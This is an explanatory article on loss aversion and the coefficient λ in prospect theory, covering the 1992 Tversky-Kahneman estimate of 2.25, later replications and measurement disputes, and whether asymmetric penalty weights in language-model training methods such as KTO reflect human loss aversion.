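# Loss aversion in human judgement, and whether asymmetric penalties in machine learning objectives reflect it

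## What loss aversion is, and how a learning objective can be asymmetric

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it a central part of prospect theory, the account of choice under uncertainty that they published in 1979. Economists have since used it to explain things such as share prices and the hours people choose to work. Researchers still disagree about how strong it is and how many people show it.

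Machine learning has an asymmetry that looks similar. A learning algorithm improves a model by penalising its errors, and engineers can make some errors count for more than others. Some researchers cite loss aversion as a reason to do this in methods for training language models on human judgements, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after the two psychologists. Whether such a penalty reflects how people treat losses depends on the size and origin of each asymmetry.

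### Gains, losses and the coefficient λ

Prospect theory attaches value to changes in a person's wealth, whereas traditional economic theory attaches it to their total wealth. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, which is often what they have now but can also be what they expected to have. The value function converts each gain or loss into a subjective value. It is zero at the reference point and, for a loss-averse person, steeper for losses than for gains. The loss aversion coefficient, λ, is the ratio of the weight a person gives a loss to the weight they give an equal gain. A person is loss averse if λ is above 1, neutral if it is 1, and loss tolerant if it is below 1.

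The simplest value function makes value proportional to money and multiplies losses by λ:

v(x) = x for gains, and v(x) = λx for losses.

Suppose someone with this value function can take or refuse a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. The win adds half of 150 and the loss subtracts half of 100λ, so the toss is worth 75 − 50λ, which is positive only if λ is below 1.5. A neutral person, whose λ is 1, values the toss at 25, its average payoff in dollars, and accepts. Someone with a λ of 2.25, the figure researchers quote most often, values it at −37.5 and refuses. The choice depends on whether λ is below the ratio of the win to the loss. The online lesson *Loss aversion* uses a toss that wins $550 or loses $500, which has the same average payoff of $25, but anyone whose λ is above 1.1 should turn it down.

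The answer also depends on the reference point. Suppose the player has already handed over the $100 stake and measures gains and losses from what remains. Refusing returns the stake, a gain of $100. Accepting leads to a gain of $250 or nothing, worth $125 on average. Neither choice can now lead to a loss, so λ drops out and the player accepts, whatever her λ. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, point out that λ also cancels when every outcome of a gamble is a loss, because it multiplies every term. Researchers therefore need mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss, to measure λ from risky choices.

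### Risk aversion, diminishing sensitivity and status quo bias

Risk aversion is the pattern of choosing a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff, and loss aversion is one possible cause. The older explanation is that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, but this explains choices over small stakes poorly. If value is the logarithm of total wealth, a person refuses the coin toss to win $150 or lose $100 only when she owns less than $300. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a curve bent enough to make a financially comfortable person refuse would also make her refuse extremely favorable large gambles. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) gives this as one reason to take loss aversion seriously. A kink in the curve at the reference point produces caution over small sums without requiring such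 extreme caution over large ones.

Loss-averse people can also seek risk. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, treat loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity as separate principles. Diminishing sensitivity means that a change matters less the further it lies from the reference point, so losing a second $100 hurts less than losing the first. If the value function takes the square root of the amount and multiplies losses by λ, a sure loss of $100 is worth −10λ, and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing is worth about −7λ. The gamble is therefore better at any positive λ.

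Curvature also changes what a refused toss implies about λ. With square roots, the $150/$100 toss breaks even at a λ of about 1.22 instead of 1.5. An experimenter who sees only the refusal has to assume, or separately measure, the shape of the curve before using the refusal to estimate λ. Probability weighting complicates the estimate further, because a person may treat a 50 percent chance of losing differently from a 50 percent chance of winning. Köbberling and Wakker (2005), in *An Index of Loss Aversion*, split a person's attitude to risk into the basic curve for money, the weighting of probabilities, and loss aversion. In their view, loss aversion accounts for much of the risk aversion that researchers commonly observe.

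Status quo bias is a preference for doing nothing or for keeping to an earlier decision. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for it by giving students the same options with and without one presented as the status quo. In one version of a question, the student had inherited money and had to choose an investment. In the other, most of the inheritance was already in one of the investments, and the student could leave it there at no cost. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that an option chosen half the time in a pair with no status quo would be chosen 59 percent of the time if it were the status quo. With four equally popular options, they estimated that being the status quo would raise an option's share from 25 percent to 38.5 percent.

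Loss aversion would produce this pattern if people count what they give up as a loss and what they get in exchange as a gain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention that habit, convenience or a public commitment to the earlier choice would also produce it. Loss aversion can also affect choices when keeping the status quo is not an option. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, give the case of a trainee whose post is ending and who has to choose between new jobs. People in this position still weigh the drawbacks of each new job more heavily than its advantages.

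### Several definitions of λ

"How many times more a loss counts than an equal gain" sounds like a single number. Researchers have made it precise in several ways:

- The ratio of values divides the value of losing an amount by the value of gaining it, −v(−x)/v(x). Kahneman and Tversky's original definition requires this to exceed 1 at every size x. Their 1992 estimate in effect takes the ratio at one dollar.
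- The ratio of slopes at the reference point, which Köbberling and Wakker propose, compares how steeply the curve leaves zero on each side. It looks only at the kink.
- The slope comparison at every size asks whether the curve is at least as steep at a loss of x as at a gain of x, for all x. A researcher can average the slope ratios to get a coefficient.

When value is proportional to money on each side, all of these give the same λ. They give different values when the curve bends differently for losses and for gains. Suppose the value of a gain is x to the power 0.8 and the value of a loss is −2 times x to the power 0.9, with x in dollars. The ratio of values is 2 at $1, about 3.2 at $100, and about 1.3 at one cent. An analyst who takes the ratio at one unit would therefore report a λ of 2 if the choices were recorded in dollars, but about 1.3 if the same choices were recorded in cents.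 The slope ratio at the reference point is even less useful with this curve, because it shrinks to zero as the amounts do. Brown and colleagues note that the dependence on scale disappears if the two powers are equal, which is one reason to assume they are.

The disagreement is large in real data too. Abdellaoui and colleagues questioned 48 economics students in France, whose monthly income was about 8,000 francs, about hypothetical sums of up to 100,000 francs. They used chains of choices to match each loss to the gain that would exactly offset it, so they didn't have to assume a particular shape for the curve. They first found the larger loss for which a 50% chance of losing it, and otherwise losing nothing, was as bad as the original loss for certain. Then they found the prize that would make a coin toss between winning it and suffering the larger loss just acceptable. Finally, they found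 the sure gain that was as good as a 50% chance of the prize. From the resulting curves they calculated λ under five definitions. Two of these are stricter than the ones above, because they compare every loss with every gain, whatever their sizes.

| What the definition compares | Median λ | Loss-averse students, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a loss and of an equal gain | 1.69 | 39 |
| Slopes on either side of the reference point | 2.54 | 35 |
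| Slopes at a loss and at an equal gain | 1.48 | 30 |
| Lowest value per franc among losses, highest among gains | 0.74 | 15 |
| Lowest slope among losses, highest among gains | 0.43 | 13 |

The medians below 1 do not mean that most students were loss tolerant. Under the two strict definitions, only two students and one student, respectively, were clearly loss tolerant. The coefficients under these definitions compare nearly the least favourable loss with nearly the most favourable gain, so they are low for almost anyone whose value function is curved. The slope ratio at the reference point can instead be very high, and one student's was 71, because it relies on the smallest amounts in the experiment, where a small change in an answer changes the ratio a lot. Even the median ratio of values fell from 1.97 for the smallest sums to 1.69 for the largest. Two published figures for λ can therefore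 differ even when there is no difference between the people in the studies.

### How a language model learns from human feedback

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it using human ratings of its replies to a set of prompts. A rater may mark a single reply as desirable or undesirable with a thumbs up or thumbs down, or may pick the better of two replies.

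An algorithm then changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the favoured kind of reply more probable and the other kind less probable. Some developers first train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' judgements and then scores new replies. Others train the language model on the judgements directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of replies in which one is preferred, and KTO does it with single replies marked good or bad. Both methods measure changes against a reference model, a fixed copy of the language model.

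The algorithm minimises the training loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the examples and low when it does well. This is unrelated to a loss that a person suffers. At each step, the algorithm calculates how the training loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then makes a small change to every parameter, called an update, in the direction that lowers the loss. Each example contributes to the update, and the sum of these contributions determines its direction.

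A penalty weight, w, multiplies the part of the training loss that comes from undesirable outputs:

training loss = (sum over desirable outputs) + w × (sum over undesirable outputs).

Suppose a desirable reply raises one parameter by 0.3 and an undesirable reply lowers the same parameter by 0.2 times w. The parameter rises by 0.1 when w is 1, stays the same when w is 1.5, and falls by 0.1 when w is 2. The arithmetic is the same as in the coin toss, with w in place of λ. The similarity also holds in the case where λ cancels. If all the examples are undesirable, w changes the length of the step but not its direction.

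The likeness ends there, because λ describes how a person values an outcome, whereas w describes how hard an example pushes on a parameter during training. The size of that push also depends on the rest of the formula. Many training losses flatten out once the model handles an example well, and doubling a push that is already almost zero changes very little. So training a model with w at 2 does not by itself teach it to treat bad replies as twice as important as good ones. DPO's standard form has no separate w to set, since each pair enters as a single comparison between its better and its worse reply.

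### Four reasons for an unequal weight

An engineer might set w above or below 1 to model how people judge. If users feel a bad reply twice as strongly as a good one, a training loss meant to reproduce their satisfaction should give the bad reply twice the weight. A thumbs down records that the rater disliked the reply but not how much, so the engineer has to take λ from another source, such as experiments with money gambles, or try several values and keep the one that works.

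Unequal weights can also reflect a real difference in how much harm each error does. Suppose a program reads medical scans, and missing a tumour does ten times the harm of ordering a needless follow-up. The program should then flag a scan whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds one in eleven. A doctor with a λ of 1, who weighs a harm no more heavily than an equal benefit, would choose the same threshold, because the asymmetry is in the consequences.

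Sometimes desirable and undesirable outputs are weighted differently only because there are more examples of one than the other. If a data set holds 900 desirable outputs and 100 undesirable ones, a w of 9 gives the two groups equal total influence. If the counts were reversed, the balancing weight would be one ninth. This kind of weight depends on the data set, so a change in how users click would change it even if their feelings about good and bad replies stayed the same.

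The choice of weights can also depend on how the optimiser, the procedure that carries out the updates, behaves. Training losses of this kind usually use the logarithm of a reply's probability. The updates that raise a desirable reply's probability shrink as it approaches 1, but a logarithm has no lower limit, so a term that simply lowers an undesirable reply's probability can keep doing so long after the reply has become extremely rare. The lost probability shifts to other text, possibly text that no rater has ever seen. An engineer may therefore weight undesirable outputs less than desirable ones to keep training stable, which is the reverse of what loss aversion would suggest.

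A weight would reflect loss aversion only if it models how people judge. The value of w is not enough to tell, since a w of 2 could come from any of the four reasons or a mixture of them. To judge whether each asymmetric penalty in the cases that follow reflects loss aversion, we need to know which of these reasons accounts for it, and whether the weight would stay the same if the error costs, the mix of examples or the optimiser changed.

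## The 1992 experiment behind the figure 2.25

In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that most people dislike a coin toss to win or lose the same amount, and dislike it more as the amount grows. They made the value function steeper for losses to fit this, but they reported no experiment that tested the claim. Each of their choice problems offered either gains or losses, not both, and they cited a few earlier studies for the comparison between the two. The usual figure for λ comes from a 1992 experiment with 25 participants.

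### How the experiment worked

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 12 men and 13 women, all graduate students at Berkeley or Stanford with no special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions several days apart and received $25 regardless of their choices.

The students spent most of the experiment pricing 56 gambles, 28 with only gains and 28 with only losses. A computer showed each gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, with its average payoff and a list of seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list of seven then covered the range in which the student had switched between rejecting and accepting the sure amount. The experimenters took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected as the gamble's cash equivalent. If a student accepted a lower amount than one they had just rejected,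 the computer showed the problem again.

The 56 prospects can't be used to estimate λ, because none of them combines a possible gain with a possible loss. The answers show the shape of the value function and how the students weighted probabilities. For example, the median student treated a 50% chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $42.

Six of eight additional problems used mixed gambles, which could either win or lose money. In four of them, students considered a coin toss with a fixed loss and a gain that the experimenters varied. To risk losing $100, the median student wanted the chance to win $202. In the other two, students compared two coin tosses. In one of these, the first toss lost $20 or won $50, and the second lost $50 or won an amount that varied. The median student found the tosses equally attractive when that amount was $112, so it took an extra $62 of possible gain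 to offset an extra $30 of possible loss.

The last two problems repeated these comparisons with a fixed sum added to every outcome, so that nobody could lose money. Adding $70 turned the first comparison into a toss for $50 or $120 against a toss for $20 or a varying amount. Someone who thinks only about total wealth should hardly notice the extra $70 and would answer close to $182. The median answer was $149, so $29 more on the upside made up for $30 less on the downside. In the second comparison, the ratio of the upside gained to the downside given up fell from 2.01 to 1.35. This is the best evidence in the experiment that students were reacting to losses as such, since ordinary caution about money would have carried over to the shifted problems.

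### From the answers to 2.25

Tversky and Kahneman assumed that the value of a gain is the amount raised to some power, and that the value of a loss is −λ times the amount raised to a power that may differ. They weighted probabilities with two curves, one for gains and one for losses. For each student, they then found the parameters that best reproduced that student's answers. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

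Brown and colleagues point out that the article gives neither a mean for λ nor a measure of its spread. It lists each student's percentage of risk-seeking choices but not each student's λ, so readers cannot tell how many of the 25 were loss averse. Each student's λ also depends on at most six noisy answers. When the students priced the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their cash equivalents averaged only 0.55 over the six repeated gambles.

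The fitted values imply a particular price for taking a risk. Leaving probability weighting aside, a coin toss that could lose $100 is just acceptable when the possible gain G satisfies

G^0.88 = 2.25 × 100^0.88, so G = 100 × 2.25^(1/0.88) ≈ $251.

That is about $50 more than the median student asked for. The same calculation for the other three losses gives the last column here:

| Possible loss | Median gain required | Gain divided by loss | Gain implied by λ of 2.25 and exponent of 0.88 |
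|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $61 | 2.44 | $63 |
| $50 | $101 | 2.02 | $126 |
| $100 | $202 | 2.02 | $251 |
| $150 | $280 | 1.87 | $377 |

Restoring probability weighting widens the gap. On the median curves, a 50% chance has a weight of about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, which raises the implied gain from $251 to about $274. With the same exponent, $202 implies a λ of about 1.9 without the weighting and 1.7 with it.

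Some mismatch is expected, because the median λ, the median exponent and the median answer may come from different students. That can't explain all of the mismatch, since Tversky and Kahneman got essentially the same parameters when they fitted the median answers directly. The formula is also too rigid, because when the two exponents are equal, the required gain is the same multiple of the loss at every size, here about 2.5. The students' ratio fell as the stakes rose, so the predicted gain is nearly right for a $25 loss but more than a third too high for a $150 loss.

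The figure of 2.25 should also be interpreted together with its exponent. In a model where value is proportional to money, a λ of 2.25 means that people require a gain of $225 to offset a $100 loss, and the students' $202 corresponds to a λ of 2.02. Tversky and Kahneman themselves interpreted these raw answers as a coefficient of about 2.

### Why the unit of money matters

The ratio would fall as the stakes rise if the exponent were smaller for losses than for gains. For example, if the exponent stays at 0.88 for gains but drops to 0.75 for losses, a λ of 3.3 without probability weighting gives required gains of about $60, $109, $197 and $278, close to the students' answers.

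But 3.3 is correct only for amounts in dollars, because λ depends on the unit of money when the exponents for gains (α) and losses (β) differ. Switching to a unit k times smaller multiplies λ by k^(α − β), so the same choices recorded in cents give a λ of about 6.0.

The problem does not arise with the published medians, because both exponents are 0.88. It could still affect the λ of any student whose two exponents differed, and so the median λ. It also arises when someone combines 2.25 with unequal exponents from another study. The resulting model will predict different choices for the same gamble depending on whether the modeller enters it in dollars or yen.

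### What the earlier studies had found

Because the figure 2.25 comes from so few people, it matters whether the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cited in 1979 had already established loss aversion. Yechiam (2019) reviewed those studies in *Acceptable losses* and concluded that they often show people giving extra weight to very large losses but not to smaller ones. Collins (2019) gives the details in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*.

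In their most repeated sentence on loss aversion, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that losing a sum of money seems to aggravate people more than gaining it pleases them. Their source was a 1974 study by Galanter and Pliner, who had people match sums of money against other scales. Galanter and Pliner had expected a steeper curve for losses, but reported "an asymmetry of much less magnitude than would have been expected" and the same curvature on both sides. Yechiam counts this as no asymmetry at all, which goes slightly too far, because two curves can have the same curvature and different slopes, as the curves fitted in 1992 do. Still, the study gives the sentence little support. Only four of the 105 texts that quoted the sentence in full kept the reference, so few readers would have found this out.

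The other main source was a review of five studies with 30 participants between them. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that, with a single exception, the curves were considerably steeper for losses. Three of the studies account for 26 of the participants:

- Swalm questioned 13 people about sums in the thousands of dollars. For more than half of them, the curve was a straight line through the two smallest gains and the two smallest losses.
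- Grayson questioned nine people in the oil and gas business, mostly about sums above $50,000. Almost all gave extreme losses extra weight, but four of them did not do so for the smaller sums.
- Green did not ask about losses.

Experiments with small sums had found almost no loss aversion. In 1955 Davidson, Siegel and Suppes offered 15 people bets of up to 50 cents and estimated that a loss counted 1.1 times as much as a gain. Collins suggests that people may refuse bets with very large possible losses to protect a minimum they need to live on, which would not require a kink in the value function at the reference point.

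The 1992 answers do not fit this pattern, because the students asked for the highest ratio of gain to loss when the loss was smallest. But none of them could lose any money, and losing a hypothetical $25 may not feel like losing a real $25. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat fee by saying that paid and unpaid participants had given similar answers in their own experience and in an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer with several hundred people. They also cited an experiment in Beijing in which students earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Those bets paid a prize or nothing, so they provide evidence about probability weighting but not about whether real losses would change λ.

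### The 2020 replication

A team led by Kai Ruggeri of Columbia University later repeated the 1979 study on a much larger scale. They put 17 of its 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, using hypothetical sums scaled to local incomes. In 1979, 16 of the 17 problems had produced a clear majority. In the pooled data, 15 of those 16 produced a majority for the same option, though mostly a smaller one. The exception was a choice between a 20% chance of winning 4,000 and a 25% chance of winning 3,000, on which people split almost evenly. They also split evenly on the remaining problem, the same choice with losses instead of gains, which had produced no clear majority in 1979 either.

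The original argument depended on 13 comparisons between problems. The team also tested these, and 12 held up. People still gave extra weight to certain outcomes, gave small probabilities too much weight, and changed their choices when the same outcomes were described differently. The comparison that failed used the two evenly split problems to test whether preferences reverse when gains become losses.

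None of the 17 problems measures loss aversion. In one of them, people imagine they have received 2,000, then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both options are losses, so λ cancels out of the comparison. Every result in the replication could have been the same in a population with no loss aversion.

The Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health press release *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion* defines loss aversion as a preference for small guaranteed outcomes over larger risky ones. This is closer to risk aversion, which a person can show even when no loss is possible.

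### How one median became a default

Economists who simulate a market of prospect-theory investors must first choose a λ, and the 1992 article offers a complete set of parameters. Brown and colleagues list a series of finance papers that use 2.25, written by Nicholas Barberis and co-authors beginning in 2001. The figure later appeared in the paper that introduced KTO.

The exact value of λ can change what such a model predicts. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise 20% or fall 10% over a year. An investor values gains and losses in proportion to their size, but weights losses by λ, and checks the result only at the end of the year. The model predicts that the investor will buy if λ is below 2. They would therefore buy at 1.8, the bottom of the range that Brown and colleagues give for the average across studies, but not at 2.25.

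In 2020, Barberis and co-authors noted that the estimates were almost 30 years old and came from a small number of participants. Because the values played a significant role in their results, they thought it prudent to draw them from a wide range of studies instead of one.

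## Coin-toss lists: does the measured value depend on the questions asked?

Researchers often measure λ with a list of coin tosses. Each toss has the same possible gain but a different possible loss, and the person accepts or refuses each one. The smallest loss they refuse gives their λ. A list takes only a few minutes, so researchers can include it in a survey of thousands of people. However, a person's measured λ may depend on which tosses are on the list.

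### Large samples and short lists

In *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues gave lists of hypothetical coin tosses to 360 car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and to 17,360 adults in four surveys of US households. The car buyers considered six tosses, each with a possible gain of €6 and a possible loss of between €2 and €7. In three of the US surveys, the possible gain was $100 and the possible loss was $10, $25, $50 or $100. In the fourth, the gain was $20 and the losses ranged from $2 to $25.

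Mrkva and colleagues calculated λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss the person refused. Someone who would risk $25 to win $100, but not $50, would get a λ of 100/50 = 2. This is the lowest λ that fits the answers. If value is proportional to money, the person's true λ could be anything from 2 to 4.

The median λ was 2.0 in all four US surveys, and the means were between 3.3 and 3.7. About 4% of people accepted a coin toss to win or lose $100, and 25% accepted a toss to win $100 or lose $50. The car buyers were much closer to neutral, with a mean λ of 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.17). Of these buyers, 52% refused to risk €5 to win €6.

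Critics had suggested that students refuse such bets because they have little money. But the US surveys included more than 3,000 millionaires, to whom losing $100 would matter little, and their median λ was also 2. People with a higher λ also kept more of their wealth in bonds and traded shares less often, as loss aversion would predict, but these links were tiny. People whose λ was one standard deviation higher held only 0.04 standard deviations more in bonds.

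Mrkva and colleagues suggest that the car buyers' lower λ may reflect smaller stakes or a younger sample. The lists also have different maximum scores, 3 on the €6 list and 10 on the $100 list, so a few very cautious people can raise the average much more on the $100 list.

### What a person answering at random would score

Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out that someone who answers the $100 list at random will look very loss averse. There are five consistent ways to answer it. Refusing all four tosses gives a λ of 10, and refusing progressively fewer gives 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. The average is

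(10 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 3.4,

which is about what the US surveys found. Zeif and Yechiam get 3.47 because they score the fourth pattern as 1.33. The same calculation for the €6 list gives about 1.37, so a person answering at random would look more loss averse than the average car buyer.

Random answers alone can't explain the survey results, though. If someone flips a coin for each of the four answers, 11 of the 16 possible patterns are contradictory, such as refusing to risk $25 but agreeing to risk $50. Mrkva and colleagues excluded only 3.2% of participants for inconsistent answers, so at most about one person in 20 could have answered at random.

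Occasional mistakes are a bigger worry. On the $100 list, the gain is larger than the loss in three of the four tosses and equal to it in the fourth. A neutral person who carelessly refuses the $50 loss will score 2, but they can't make the opposite mistake, because the list has no unfavourable toss to accept. Taking the mean also pushes the result upwards. If one person weighs losses twice as much as gains and another does the reverse, their λs are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 although the two people are equally far from neutral. The median is less sensitive to this.

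### Changing the order and the range of losses

Zeif and Yechiam first gave the original lists to 400 online participants, half of whom saw the losses in rising order and half in random order. With a $6 gain, the mean λ was 1.59 for rising losses and 1.32 for random order. Zeif and Yechiam suggest that some people treat a rising list as a multiple-choice question and accept only the best toss. Order made no difference on the $100 list, where the mean was 2.38.

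They then made the lists symmetric, so that the $6 gain came with losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8. When the tosses were in random order, this reduced the mean λ to 0.92. The mean also varied with the wording, from 1.00 when people could "accept" or "reject" a toss to 0.84 when they chose between the toss and getting zero. Rejecting a toss keeps things as they are, so status quo bias may explain some of the refusals under the "accept" or "reject" wording.

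Further experiments changed the stakes. Here are the results for the symmetric lists:

| Even toss | People who accepted it | Mean λ | Median λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 50.7% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| $6, real money | 68.5% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| $10 | 63.8% | not measured | not measured |
| $20 | 49.8% | not measured | not measured |
| $40 | 34.5% | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| $100 | 33.5% | 1.64 | 1.43 |

A second $100 experiment gave a mean of 1.45, which brings the average at that stake to 1.54. Zeif and Yechiam conclude that loss aversion is absent for small sums, weak at $40 and clearer at $100.

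The means exaggerate the difference between the $40 and $100 lists. The smallest loss on the $40 list was $20, so nobody could score above 2, while the smallest loss on the $100 list was $25, so scores could reach 4. The medians were much closer together, and almost the same share of people accepted the even toss. Behaviour changed mainly between the $10 and $40 lists.

The scoring rule also lowers some of the figures for small stakes. A neutral person who accepts the even $6 toss but won't risk $7 gets a λ of 0.86, and someone who accepts every toss gets 0. The lowest score above zero is 0.75, so a mean of 0.64 is possible only if some people scored zero. Even so, a loss-averse group would not accept an even toss for real money 68.5% of the time, unless something else about the experiment encouraged them to play. One possibility is that the participants were risking part of an $8 balance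 the experimenters had just given them, and may have thought of losing it as a smaller gain.

Another result supports the idea that the surrounding questions matter. In the random-order group, 53% of the people who saw the original list's even $6 toss first accepted it. No earlier toss could have influenced their answers, but the estimate is imprecise because only about a sixth of the group's 199 people saw that toss first.

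Earlier work found similar effects. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) lists six features of experiments that make people look more loss averse. They include presenting the safe option as the status quo, using large numbers, and giving the cautious choice the better chance of a gain. In one of the paper's experiments, 48% of people accepted an even toss for 10 sheqels (about $3), and 22% accepted one for 100. *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2022) cites a review in which only four of 24 studies with symmetric gambles found loss-averse choices.

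### Ranking an amount against the others

*How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Walasek and Stewart, 2014) uses decision by sampling to explain why the range of amounts should matter. According to this theory, people judge a sum by comparing it with other sums they can remember, and its value is the share of those sums that are smaller. If the remembered sums are $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, then $12 is larger than two of the five and has a value of 2/5. The theory also holds that people rank gains against other gains and losses against other losses.

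The theory offers another explanation for a well-known brain-imaging study from 2007. Its participants saw gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, and their median λ was 1.93. A $10 loss and a $20 gain were each about halfway up their ranges. If value depends on rank, the two should balance, which gives a λ of 2 even for people with no general tendency to weigh losses more than gains.

Walasek and Stewart tested this by randomly assigning online participants to different ranges. The amounts ran from $6 to $20 or from $12 to $40, with eight values in each range. Pairing every gain with every loss gave 64 tosses. In the group with larger gains, a $20 loss was the biggest loss on offer, but a $20 gain beat only two of the eight gains. They estimated λ from how strongly each person's choices responded to a dollar of loss compared with a dollar of gain. They then repeated the experiment, and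 also ran a version in the laboratory where one toss could count for a tenth of its stated amounts. The median λs were:

| Gains up to | Losses up to | First experiment | Repeat | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 | $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | not tested |
| $40 | $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 | $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Loss aversion appeared when the gains covered a wider range than the losses, and mostly disappeared when the ranges matched. The reversal when losses covered the wider range was less certain, since two of the three confidence intervals in the last row reach 1. In another experiment, gains of up to $60 and losses of up to $20 gave a median loss aversion coefficient of 2.28. Swapping the ranges gave 1.01, but the theory predicts a value well below 1.

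Decision by sampling can also explain loss aversion outside the laboratory. Small payments out of a bank account are more common than small payments in, so a loss ranks higher among the debits a person remembers than an equal gain ranks among the credits. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people bring these memories into experiments, which might explain the measured value of 1.23.

### The dispute over comparing λ between lists

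André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, object that each group's λ came from a different set of tosses. When they used only the tosses that all the groups had seen, the differences in λ disappeared.

Different tosses can produce different λs even when a person's preferences stay the same. Suppose someone values both gains and losses by their square roots, so he is not loss averse, and the better a toss is on that scale, the more likely he is to accept it. In the group with larger gains, the average gain is $26 and the average loss is $13. He is less sensitive to each extra dollar around $26 than around $13, so he responds about √(26/13) ≈ 1.4 times as strongly to a dollar of loss as to a dollar of gain. An analysis that assumes value is proportional to money will give him a λ of about 1.4. It will give about 0.7 if the ranges are swapped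 and 1 if they are equal, which is much like the pattern in the experiments.

But he would accept an even $20 toss equally often in every group, and the real participants did not. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, agree that comparing the λs was a mistake. They then counted how often people accepted the shared tosses, and found large differences between the groups in the direction decision by sampling predicts.

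They also cast doubt on λ as a measure of an individual's loss aversion. Using another large set of choices, they estimated each person's λ twice, once from a random half of the person's choices and once from the other half. People who ranked in the middle on the first estimate could be among the most or the least loss averse on the second. They conclude that it is futile to estimate λ from choices to accept or reject gambles.

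André and de Langhe (2021), in *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data*, argue that a theory must also fit the data that count against it. In their view, decision by sampling fits the differences between the groups but not the pattern of choices within each group.

Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020), in *Losing my loss aversion*, tested the same people on two days. Each day, participants judged 64 coin tosses in which gains ranged from 24 to 80 and losses from 12 to 40, or the reverse. The amounts were in pence or pounds, and each person got a different combination of range and currency unit on the second day. The median λ was 1.36 on the first day and 1.41 on the second when gains had the larger range, and 0.85 and 0.79 when losses did.

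These λs are open to the same objection, but three even tosses appeared in every version. On the first day, people accepted them 30% of the time when the other tosses had larger gains and 66% of the time when the other tosses had larger losses. On the second day, the rates were 29% and 53%. So people accepted the same tosses more often when the other tosses were worse, regardless of any change in λ.

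People were only moderately consistent, with a correlation of 0.30 between their scores on the two days. Rakow and colleagues calculated that a person's first score accounted for about 12% of the variation in second-day scores that the other factors did not explain, and the range of tosses on the second day accounted for about 8%. Multiplying the stakes by 100, from pence to pounds, made little difference to λ. That comparison probably understates the effect of stakes because it leaves out people who refused every toss, most of whom saw amounts in pounds.

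The change in acceptance may not come from ranking. When the losses were larger, 86% of the tosses lost money on average, so a toss with equal gain and loss was one of the best available. Rakow and colleagues suggest that participants may feel they ought to accept some tosses and so pick the least bad. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* (Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin, 2025) tested the ranking explanation by first giving people choices with mostly low or mostly high sums, then giving everyone the same choices. With 728 participants in the final sample, it found strong evidence that the earlier sums had not changed people's preferences. The gambles offered only gains, so the result weakens the ranking explanation but does not show what happens to λ.

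### Measuring λ without assuming the shape of the curve

The list method usually assumes that value is proportional to money and that people give a 50% chance the same weight for gains and losses. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, show why the second assumption matters. Someone who treats a 50% chance of winning as 0.5 and a 50% chance of losing as 0.4 can be indifferent to a coin toss with equal stakes and still have a λ of 1.25. They add that the two weights are usually close on average, so the difference is more likely to affect individual scores than the average of a large group.

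Like Abdellaoui and colleagues, they use a chain of choices to match a gain with the loss that offsets it. They start from a toss that is just acceptable, such as one between winning €10 and losing €8. They then find the sure gain that is as good as a 50% chance of winning €10, and the sure loss that is as bad as a 50% chance of losing €8. Because the two chances offset each other in the toss, the two sure amounts must also offset each other. If the sure gain is €4 and the sure loss is €3, then λ is 4/3, or about 1.33. The result doesn't depend on how the person weights a 50% chance, because the same weights apply in the toss and in the choices that determine the sure amounts.

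Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used this method with 242 students in Rotterdam. Some faced hypothetical stakes of around €10, and others faced hypothetical stakes 200 times as large. The median λ was between about 1.25 and 1.45, with no significant difference between small and large stakes when they compared individuals. When they instead fitted a line to the median answers, λ was 1.41 for small stakes and 1.68 for large ones, a significant difference. The size of the stakes may therefore have some effect, but loss aversion was still present at the small stakes, where 78 of 120 students facing known odds were loss averse and 20 were loss tolerant.

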